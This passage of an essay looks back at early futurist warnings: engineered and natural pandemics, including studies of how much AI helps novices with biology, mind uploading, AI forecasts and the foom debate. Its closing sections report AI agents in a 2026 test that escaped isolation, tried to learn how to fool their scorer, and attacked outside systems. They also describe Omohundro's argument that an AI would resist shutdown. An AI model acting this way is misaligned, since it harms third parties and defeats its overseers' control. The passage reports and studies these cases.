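| 1984 | The Rajneeshee cult contaminates food in Oregon | Deliberate, by a small group | None, but 751 people fell ill |
| 2001 | Anthrax letters in the United States | Deliberate, probably by one person | 5 |

The anthrax letters arrived a few weeks after September 11 and seemed to confirm the fear of a lone attacker. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. Joy had feared people who needed only knowledge, but if the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the country's leading anthrax specialists, with decades of practice and a government laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum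 Shinrikyo had money and members with scientific training, but its germ attacks killed no one, unlike its attacks with nerve gas.

Scientists have since shown that they can make viruses without a natural sample. A team in New York announced in 2002 that it had assembled poliovirus from made-to-order DNA, and American researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. A team in Edmonton reported in 2018 that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. All of these experiments needed skilled teams, so they did not show how soon an amateur could do the same.

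In 2011 one research group in the Netherlands and another in the United States made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. They hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics thought the risk of an accident or theft outweighed this benefit. An American advisory board asked the journals to withhold the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed this restriction in 2017.

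Bostrom's claim that dangerous findings would be hard to contain held up here, since even a government board that tried to withhold some gave up within months. Neither side had good figures on the danger. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, looked into the dispute and had not seen any systematic assessment of the risks of such research.

### Covid-19

Governments have reported around seven million deaths from Covid-19, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. Estimates that include unreported deaths are much higher. Capital FM's *Origins of COVID-19 Still Unknown as Probe Remains Inconclusive* puts the toll at 20 million or more and the economic losses at over $10 trillion.

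The two main explanations for the origin of Covid-19 are that the virus passed from animals to people, perhaps through the wildlife trade, and that it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known patients had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. But the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat viruses, and before the pandemic it was a partner in a proposal to alter some of them. Nobody has found an animal that carried the virus before the outbreak, or a laboratory record of the virus from that time.

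In June 2025, a panel of 27 experts advising the World Health Organization reported on the origins of COVID-19 after more than three years of work. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, told reporters that the available evidence best supported an animal origin, but that the panel had been unable to investigate or exclude a lab leak, according to TerraDaily. The panel found little support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, China had not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. One panel member resigned that week and three more took their names off the report. The other 23 members published a summary in *Nature*, *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026).

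American officials have moved towards the leak explanation. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced some government Covid websites with a page that presents a leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, influencing intelligence assessments of the question (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's Covid response, was almost sure of a natural origin when he began that job, but Turley's *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (2026) quotes him as now thinking a leak more likely. Jha's current view deserves some weight because it reverses his earlier one, but none of these interventions supplied the records that the panel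 had asked China for.

The best attempt to put probabilities on Covid's origin is Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024). Forecasters with an outstanding record on other questions debated the evidence for about two months. They gave 74% to a natural origin, 25% to a research accident and 1% to anything else.

The Oxford participants had given a 60% chance to a natural pandemic that killed a million people by 2100 and 30% to an engineered one. If the risk is steady from year to year, the chances by 2026 were 16% for a natural pandemic and 7% for an engineered one. Someone who accepted these estimates and knew only that one such pandemic had struck should have been a little over 70% sure that it was natural. That is close to the later forecasters' answer, but the two groups used different categories. The survey had no category for a laboratory leak of a virus that nobody had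 engineered.

| How the pandemic began | Oxford survey category | Winner of the Rees–Pinker bet, on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| An animal infected someone outside a laboratory | Natural | Pinker |
| A laboratory leaked a virus collected from the wild | Unclear | Rees |
| A laboratory leaked a virus that researchers had altered | Engineered | Rees |

### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees first offered the bet in 2002, when *Wired* was collecting long-range predictions. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, from Hennessy's View, quotes his book, in which he described staking $1,000 that bioterror or "bioerror" would have killed a million people by 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack.

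The terms on the Long Bets website were looser. For Rees to win, one event had to cause a million casualties within six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. Indirect deaths did not count, but casualties included people who needed hospital treatment, so Rees could win with far fewer than a million deaths.

Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. He argued that people overestimate any disaster they can easily imagine, and that audiences take pessimists more seriously than optimists. He added that few people want to kill at random, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ. He also thought extreme events of a kind that had never happened before were very unlikely. This last argument is stronger against terrorism than against accidents, because the 1977 flu was probably an accident and came fairly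 close to the bet's threshold.

Covid-19 easily passed the bet's threshold. When the bet came due in the first week of January 2021, most experts believed the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men immediately agreed by email to wait, because they couldn't rule out a lab leak.

In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. They took this rule from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Shortly before the deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who favours the leak theory, pointed out in *Wuhan wager* that the list included China's own agency, which was never likely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. The FBI and the US Department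 of Energy had both leaned towards a leak by 2023, but they are not public health agencies.

Metaculus resolved *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule. But he thought Rees had probably been right about the facts. He told Ridley that he remained uncertain but would "go with .6 for the lab leak", and Rees also now thought a leak more likely than not. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) agreed that his victory would not resolve the scientific question. The rule had tested whether cautious agencies would accuse a laboratory, and it was easy to predict that they wouldn't.

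### Did official forecasters do better?

Governments worried more about natural pandemics than the futurists did. In November 2008, four months after the Oxford conference, the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2025*. *Global Trends 2025* described a new, highly transmissible respiratory disease that might emerge by 2025 in a crowded area where people lived close to animals, such as parts of China or South-East Asia. It named bird flu as the most likely cause but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus. The description fits Covid-19 well, except possibly for the close contact with animals. Britain's first public National Risk Register, also published in 2008, ranked pandemic influenza highest for impact and allowed for up to 750,000 deaths.

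The World Economic Forum's annual survey of business leaders and other experts ranked infectious disease second for impact in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The ranking published in January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan, placed infectious disease tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood.

A high ranking did not guarantee good preparation. Britain had bought drugs and written plans for influenza. For other emerging diseases, the 2017 edition of its risk register gave a figure of up to 100 deaths, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the country. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". An international index of readiness had placed the United States first and Britain second in 2019, and both suffered badly. Governments seem to have learned more from recent failure than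 from any ranking. South Korea botched its response to MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. It then changed its rules so that laboratories could start testing quickly, and it did much better than Britain and the United States in 2020.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Aum Shinrikyo failed at biological weapons despite its money, which suggests that a lack of skill is a large part of what stops attackers. AI might change this by giving beginners expert advice, and researchers have measured this effect in several ways since 2025.

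*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared AI models with expert virologists on practical laboratory problems. The virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The questions were deliberately hard to look up, so the result weakens the idea that models know only what is in textbooks.

For its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic gave groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans, and scores averaged 25% for people who had only the internet and 63% for those who also had the model, about 2.5 times as high. Each group had only about ten people, so the true ratio could be quite different. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training acquire such a weapon, and released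 it with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025.

The largest trial so far tested laboratory work rather than planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, describes how 153 beginners spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. They were randomly assigned to have access to AI models or only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

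For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters on the overall danger. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected that to take until after 2030, but o3 had already done it when the institute checked. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. The Oxford participants' 2008 estimate of 30% is equivalent to about 0.4% a year for a disaster ten times as large, so they were somewhat more worried than the experts were about a world without such AI.

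The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Those available in December 2026 are much more capable and may help beginners more, although better advice cannot fully replace practice. For now, the bench trial is the best evidence against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, because half of the participants could ask for almost any knowledge they wanted and nearly all of them still failed. Nobody has tested whether a determined person with a later model and more time would succeed, and nobody knows whether an engineered germ could kill everyone.

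The warning about research accidents has held up much better. A research accident probably caused the 1977 flu pandemic, and careful forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that another caused Covid-19.

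## What became of the fear of uploaded minds?

By December 2026 nobody had copied a human mind into a computer, and the most advanced simulations of whole animals could not learn. The early futurists' main fears about uploading assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, which now looks very unlikely.

Most Extropians hoped for mind uploading. An upload could keep backups of itself, so a fatal accident would erase only its memories since the last backup. The fears began with an upload's potential to make working copies of itself or run much faster than a human brain.

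### One upload that outruns everyone

The scenario at the top of Bostrom's list of "shrieks" begins with a single successful upload. Someone makes it smarter by running it faster, giving it more hardware or streamlining its design. Beyond a certain point it starts to improve itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at roughly human level. It could then perfect designs for nanotechnology and stop anyone else from uploading, and the future would reflect the preferences of one "egoistical upload".

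An upload could be dangerous even though it would start with human values instead of a programmer's mistakes, because many humans would make bad dictators. Bostrom listed the upload ahead of a flawed superintelligence. In the same paper, he said it might be important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI, but he did not explain how the two ideas fit together.

### Many copies on low wages

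In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) described a danger that could arise without anyone intending harm. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care how many copies of her exist. She agrees to each new copy as long as it could repay the loan for its computer and still earn enough to find life worth living.

If an uploaded contract lawyer is willing to copy herself, each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so their pay falls until it is near the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. A few willing uploads are enough, even if most refuse to copy themselves. There are then more lawyers than ever, but a large share of those working are copies of the same woman, and many other lawyers lose their jobs.

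Hanson expected the uploads' values to change too. Those willing to work for the lowest wages would make the most copies, and lenders would look for more people like them. Before long, most uploads would be people who valued life "even when life is hard or short". They would give up any comfort that did not make them more productive, though they would not become as poor as possible.

This prospect excited him, and he thought it "rather likely". Total wealth would rise, so humans who owned shares or property could grow richer while their wages collapsed. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper, making the eventual change more sudden and giving the first uploads a bigger advantage over later ones. In his darkest passage, he warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions of duplicates and torture them into working as slaves.

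### Which would come first?

Bostrom's scenario assumes that uploads come before human-level AI, and Hanson put the same condition in his title. If AI came first, a self-improving program could already be far more capable than any upload by the time the first one ran, and employers could copy the program instead of an uploaded lawyer.

Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people would ever face. He compared uploading to moving old software onto a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the software if she knows the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same argument in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought engineers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes, but not an explanation of how these produce intelligence.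 They also thought people could measure progress towards uploading, whereas nobody knew how far away AI was.

Others had doubted this order from the start. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is tedious. Partial success also favours AI, because uploading a particular brain requires copying all of it, while someone building an AI can borrow a single useful trick. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted this, and wrote that simulating the cortex's small circuits and learning rules might produce a general learning system.

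Yudkowsky reached a similar view in August 1999, after den Otter checked one of his sources. Yudkowsky had been citing a paper by Merkle for the claim that a huge project could upload one person by 2040, but den Otter could not find the date in it. Yudkowsky looked again, agreed, and noticed that the paper proposed only a wiring diagram of the brain, which he thought would be "a useful hint for AIers". He still remembered seeing the 2040 estimate somewhere. With nanotechnology, he expected uploading about four years after the first assembler.

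Merkle forecast in 1989 that about $1 billion and the technology available 10 to 20 years later would be enough to determine the structure of a human brain. Nobody provided the money, and $1 billion would not have been enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, puts the cost of scanning one human brain with today's electron microscopes at around $100 billion.

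### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap on a 2007 workshop of invited experts in Oxford. The roadmap divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation, much as Bostrom had in his earlier description of uploading. The scans must be fine enough to show the synapses, the connections between neurons. Software must then trace every neuron from one brain slice to the next and estimate how each part behaves. The finished model also needs a simulated body and surroundings.

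Nobody knew how much detail the model would need, but most of the experts thought the answer lay in the range below. The dates are the earliest that a $1 million computer could run a human brain in real time, given a fast and a slow trend in the price of computing.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
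| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

A project with $1 billion could start 11 years sooner on the fast trend and 19 years sooner on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the middle row is sufficient, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. On the slow trend, only the billion-dollar project could start before mid-century, in 2049. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) later found a significant chance of success before 2064, provided that emulation is feasible.

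Computing has already fallen behind the fast trend. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion suitable operations a second, so even the top row would require about 15,000 of them. A $1 million budget would allow $67 per chip. The slow trend's dates are all still in the future.

The roadmap is also relevant to how suddenly a takeover like the one Bostrom described could happen. If computing power were the last obstacle, researchers would emulate larger and larger animals as computers improved, and everyone would have time to prepare. If the last obstacle were scan resolution or our understanding of neurons, computers would already be powerful enough, and a small project might progress quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the likeliest obstacles were computing power and money for scanning facilities. According to *State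 of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the latest large review, the main obstacle is now a shortage of good experimental data.

That looks like the more dangerous case, but a breakthrough would still be hard to achieve in secret. The LessWrong memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff and about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that without nanotechnology, uploading needs a huge laboratory and "you can't hide the lab".

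### How much of a brain has anyone mapped?

| Nervous system | Neurons | Compared with a human brain (about 86 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, mapped in 1986 | 302 | 1 in 285 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 84,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Female fruit fly's brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 1 in 618,000 |
| Male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, 2026 | Over 166,000 | 1 in 518,000 |
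| Whole mouse brain, not yet mapped | About 70 million | 1 in 1,200 |

The 2024 map was the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the male fly's map in *A connectomics milestone*, after a ten-year collaboration between Google and the Janelia Research Campus. The map has 125 million connections and more neurons than any other brain map. It includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the neurons that drive the muscles. Januszewski and Jain write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

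The mouse map covers only about one five-hundredth of the animal's brain, but unlike the fly maps, it includes recordings of neural activity. Before slicing the tissue, the MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such paired records of wiring and activity "exceptionally rare" and reports that no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

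Money is another obstacle. The same review estimates that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. For the mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes. The field is also small, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation.

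A map of an animal's neural wiring does not guarantee a faithful simulation. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring for 40 years, yet the most advanced simulation of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces only basic movement. It does not copy any particular worm, and it cannot learn because its connections never change. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately. People have since tried, but 18 years later nobody has succeeded.

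### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, described a simulation based on the 2024 map of the fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the simulation has more than 125,000 neurons, or about one for every 690,000 in a human brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The model controls a virtual fly that walks and grooms itself.

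Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the measure, but he acknowledged two large gaps. The map did not include the fly's body, so Eon had to guess how the brain's commands reach the legs. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories.

Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, posted a comparison in which her team connected a simulation of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used machine learning to train the combination to walk. It learned to walk, even though roundworms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had also used such training to join its pieces together. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly.

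Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same reasons. If a worm's wiring also produces a convincing walk, the walk can't show that a model meets this definition. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the review, told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model. Eon's advisers include Hanson and Sandberg.

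Real emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the review's summary. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and a human has about 86 billion.

### AI first

AI systems already do much skilled work, while researchers have yet to successfully emulate even a worm's brain. Yudkowsky's guess in 1999 that AI would come before uploading is therefore almost certainly right. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reaches the same conclusion, though it relies heavily on the review by Zanichelli and colleagues and so adds little independent evidence. Its author thinks that even a superintelligence would probably need a year or more to produce a human upload, because people or robots would still have to prepare the tissue, image it and test the method on mice.

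Hanson was right that designing a mind by hand is extremely hard, but wrong to treat copying brains as the way around this. Engineers found another way, training large networks on data, which also produces abilities that nobody fully understands. The sceptics were right that AI would come before emulation, but their argument that brain research would help AI first explains little of what happened. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Recently, AI has helped brain research more than brain research has helped AI, by tracing neurons that people once had to trace by hand.

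An upload that appears after superintelligent AI could hardly get ahead of everyone else, so Bostrom's scenario is now much less worrying, whether or not he was right about what an upload would do.

### Copies that are not uploads

Hanson's economics depends less on uploads. Hanson (1998) told the Extropians in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he had modelled the effects of "uploads or AIs" together. If machines could replace human workers, the economy might grow ten times as fast or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* added that wages should rise first, because machines initially make people more productive in the jobs they keep. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore not count against his model.

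The assumption that copies would be cheap now seems to fit AI better than early uploads. In 1994 Hanson supposed that a brain would need about 10^15 instructions a second. The LessWrong memo's estimate is 300 to 1,000 times higher, and by its figures, holding one upload in memory would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips. At that rate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads.

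Other parts of Hanson's argument apply less well to AIs that aren't uploads. The contract lawyer's pay stops falling when her copies would no longer find life worth living, but the pay for a program's work may have no such limit. An upload also earns its own wages, whereas Hanson wrote that having loyal human-level AIs would be more like "owning a hundred human slaves", which would leave the owner hardly any reason to work. Someone who owned no AIs would lose their wages and have no income from AIs to replace them. In a footnote, Hanson gave readers who expected AI first the same advice as those who expected uploads, which was to save more and to own something besides their ability to work.

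## What did the early warnings about AI get right and wrong?

AI has proved as important as the early futurists expected, but it came later than the Singularity Institute predicted and through a method the institute had rejected. The warnings included separate claims about dates, method, speed and danger.

### Dates

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion operations a second. Based on the historical trend in computer speeds, he expected a supercomputer to reach that level by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Supercomputers reached it several years early, but even the fastest computer of 2010 could not hold a conversation, because nobody knew how to write the program. Moravec had no similar trend for predicting how quickly people would learn to make intelligent software. He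 partly allowed for this, and expected robots with human intelligence to be common only by about 2038.

His figure also left out the computation needed for learning. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A machine doing ten trillion operations a second would take more than 60,000 years to do that many.

The people who planned to build a superintelligence made worse forecasts. In March 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superintelligent. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a forecast his institute had made by October 2000, that its own AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding, but the central estimate had still moved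 ten years closer in nineteen months. Early in 2001 an older member of the Extropians' list wondered whether he would live to see it, and Yudkowsky told him that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | A supercomputer as powerful as a brain by about 2010 | Happened early |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, with four years left |
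| 1999 | Kurzweil | A machine passes for human in conversation by 2029 | Has happened in short tests |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Its own AI surpasses humans by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | The Singularity in about 2045 | Open |

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked rash to many people when he gave it. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil had a longer and stricter test in mind, but his date for the largest question he addressed now looks reasonable, despite his poor record on smaller predictions.

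### Method

The Singularity Institute planned to program an AI by hand. In 2001 its volunteers were designing a programming language, Flare, for the project. According to the documentation, Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yudkowsky also wrote two long designs for the AI. In 2005 he told potential recruits that his latest theory might mean the project needed very few programmers, though they would have to be brilliant.

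In October 2000 the institute denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power", and said it was willing to duplicate the mind's complexity piece by piece.

Adding data and computing power is roughly what worked. A neural network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. To train a language model, engineers give the network a passage of text and make it predict the next word. A standard procedure then adjusts each number slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, which requires a lot of knowledge and some reasoning. Engineers then train it further on conversations that people have rated and on tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming.

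*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* attributes the institute's mistake to the AI research of the time, which resembled ordinary programming much more than today's does. That is a fair excuse for choosing the wrong method, but not for being so confident in it. The essay says its author only skimmed some of the old designs, but no important later system seems to have used them.

The shift from written rules to trained networks changed the danger in two ways. First, training a leading model takes data centres visible from the air, so a government could find the builders. Second, nobody writes the rules that a network ends up following, so nobody can check its goals by reading the code. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to specify an AI's goals and worried that they would specify the wrong ones. Today's engineers can only train a model and then test whether it behaves as they hoped.

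### Speed

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how suddenly AI would take off. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very fast.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had seen. The team had a head start of many years, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson thought that even a demonstration of modern software,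 sent back in time, would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He then listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the others, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Other conditions keep rivals close together, and he thought the most important was that information leaks. No single group had got far ahead in farming or industry, because neighbours could copy what worked.

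Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's conditions but added one he considered decisive, "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. Engelbart's mouse made his programmers slightly more productive, whereas each version of a seed AI would be a better programmer than the last. Yudkowsky's precedent was the human brain, which he argued has much the same architecture as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees don't outperform humans in any branch of science.

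In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. In this scenario, a small team has some deep insights, works on them for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and the intelligence explosion follows. One reason he thought a small team could do this was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. When Hanson pressed him in 2008 on how large the jump might be, he suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

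The leading AI models have come from companies with thousands of employees and enormous computing budgets, rather than from a small team in a basement. The models learned from a large share of everything people have put online, which supports Hanson's view that an AI would need a great deal of content. Information has also leaked between companies, as he expected, because researchers publish or change employers and rivals study each other's products. By late 2026, the best models that anyone could download were only a few months behind the best commercial ones. Several companies in at least two countries have reached each stage of progress within months of one another, and no AI has overturned the world economy in a week.

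But Hanson did not foresee this kind of AI either. In a post called "I Heart Cyc" he praised a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a database by hand for decades. Such knowledge did turn out to matter, but the network learns it by itself, using one fairly simple procedure. Engineers use almost the same design for translation, programming and predicting the shapes of proteins. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a general architecture than to Hanson's of many separate, slowly improving tools.

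Recursion has also begun, with AI models now writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing part of their research. Safety researchers depend on them too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a break-in by AI agents. There were too many long transcripts to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

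So far the recursion has not put any company far ahead of the others, partly because every leading company has it. But a small lead could still become a large one. Suppose a company three months ahead of its rivals gets AI that makes its research ten times as fast. By the time they get the same speedup, it will have done the equivalent of two and a half years of work at the old speed. Whether that would be enough to dominate them depends on how much research can speed up before it has to wait for new chips and slow experiments. Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would get to this point, but his claim about what happens once AI does nearly all of its own research is still untested.

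### Why a harmless goal might do harm

Bostrom's example of a programming mistake is a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a problem. He wrote that people might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal", so that the machine puts solving the problem above the people who wanted it solved. AI systems have since proved difficult theorems in ordinary data centres, but this is weak evidence against his warning, because he was writing about a machine so powerful that people couldn't stop it.

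Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made a more general argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. His published talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that even a chess robot could be dangerous.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that chooses whatever action it expects to lead to the most wins. It will win nothing if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, and more money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft or murder, so it has a reason to break into computers, rob banks, and even kill someone who keeps trying to switch it off. Omohundro compared the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

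Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because the same steps apply to almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes them as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and he later proposed giving machines cooperative goals and building a legal system to restrain them. This qualification makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, because if a machine doesn't grab resources, its makers may have counteracted the drive.

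The machines of 2008 were too weak to pursue any goal in the open world, so for many years people judged the argument mostly by whether it sounded reasonable.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent got software with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

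Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that the agents were mostly not after the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, writes that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI was not checking the transcripts, and the agents could have passed just by handing in the flags.

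Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
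| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and in July it disclosed three incidents of its own in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident, involving one run, among transcripts its first search had missed. In all four, Anthropic's instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a setup error had given the model a real connection.

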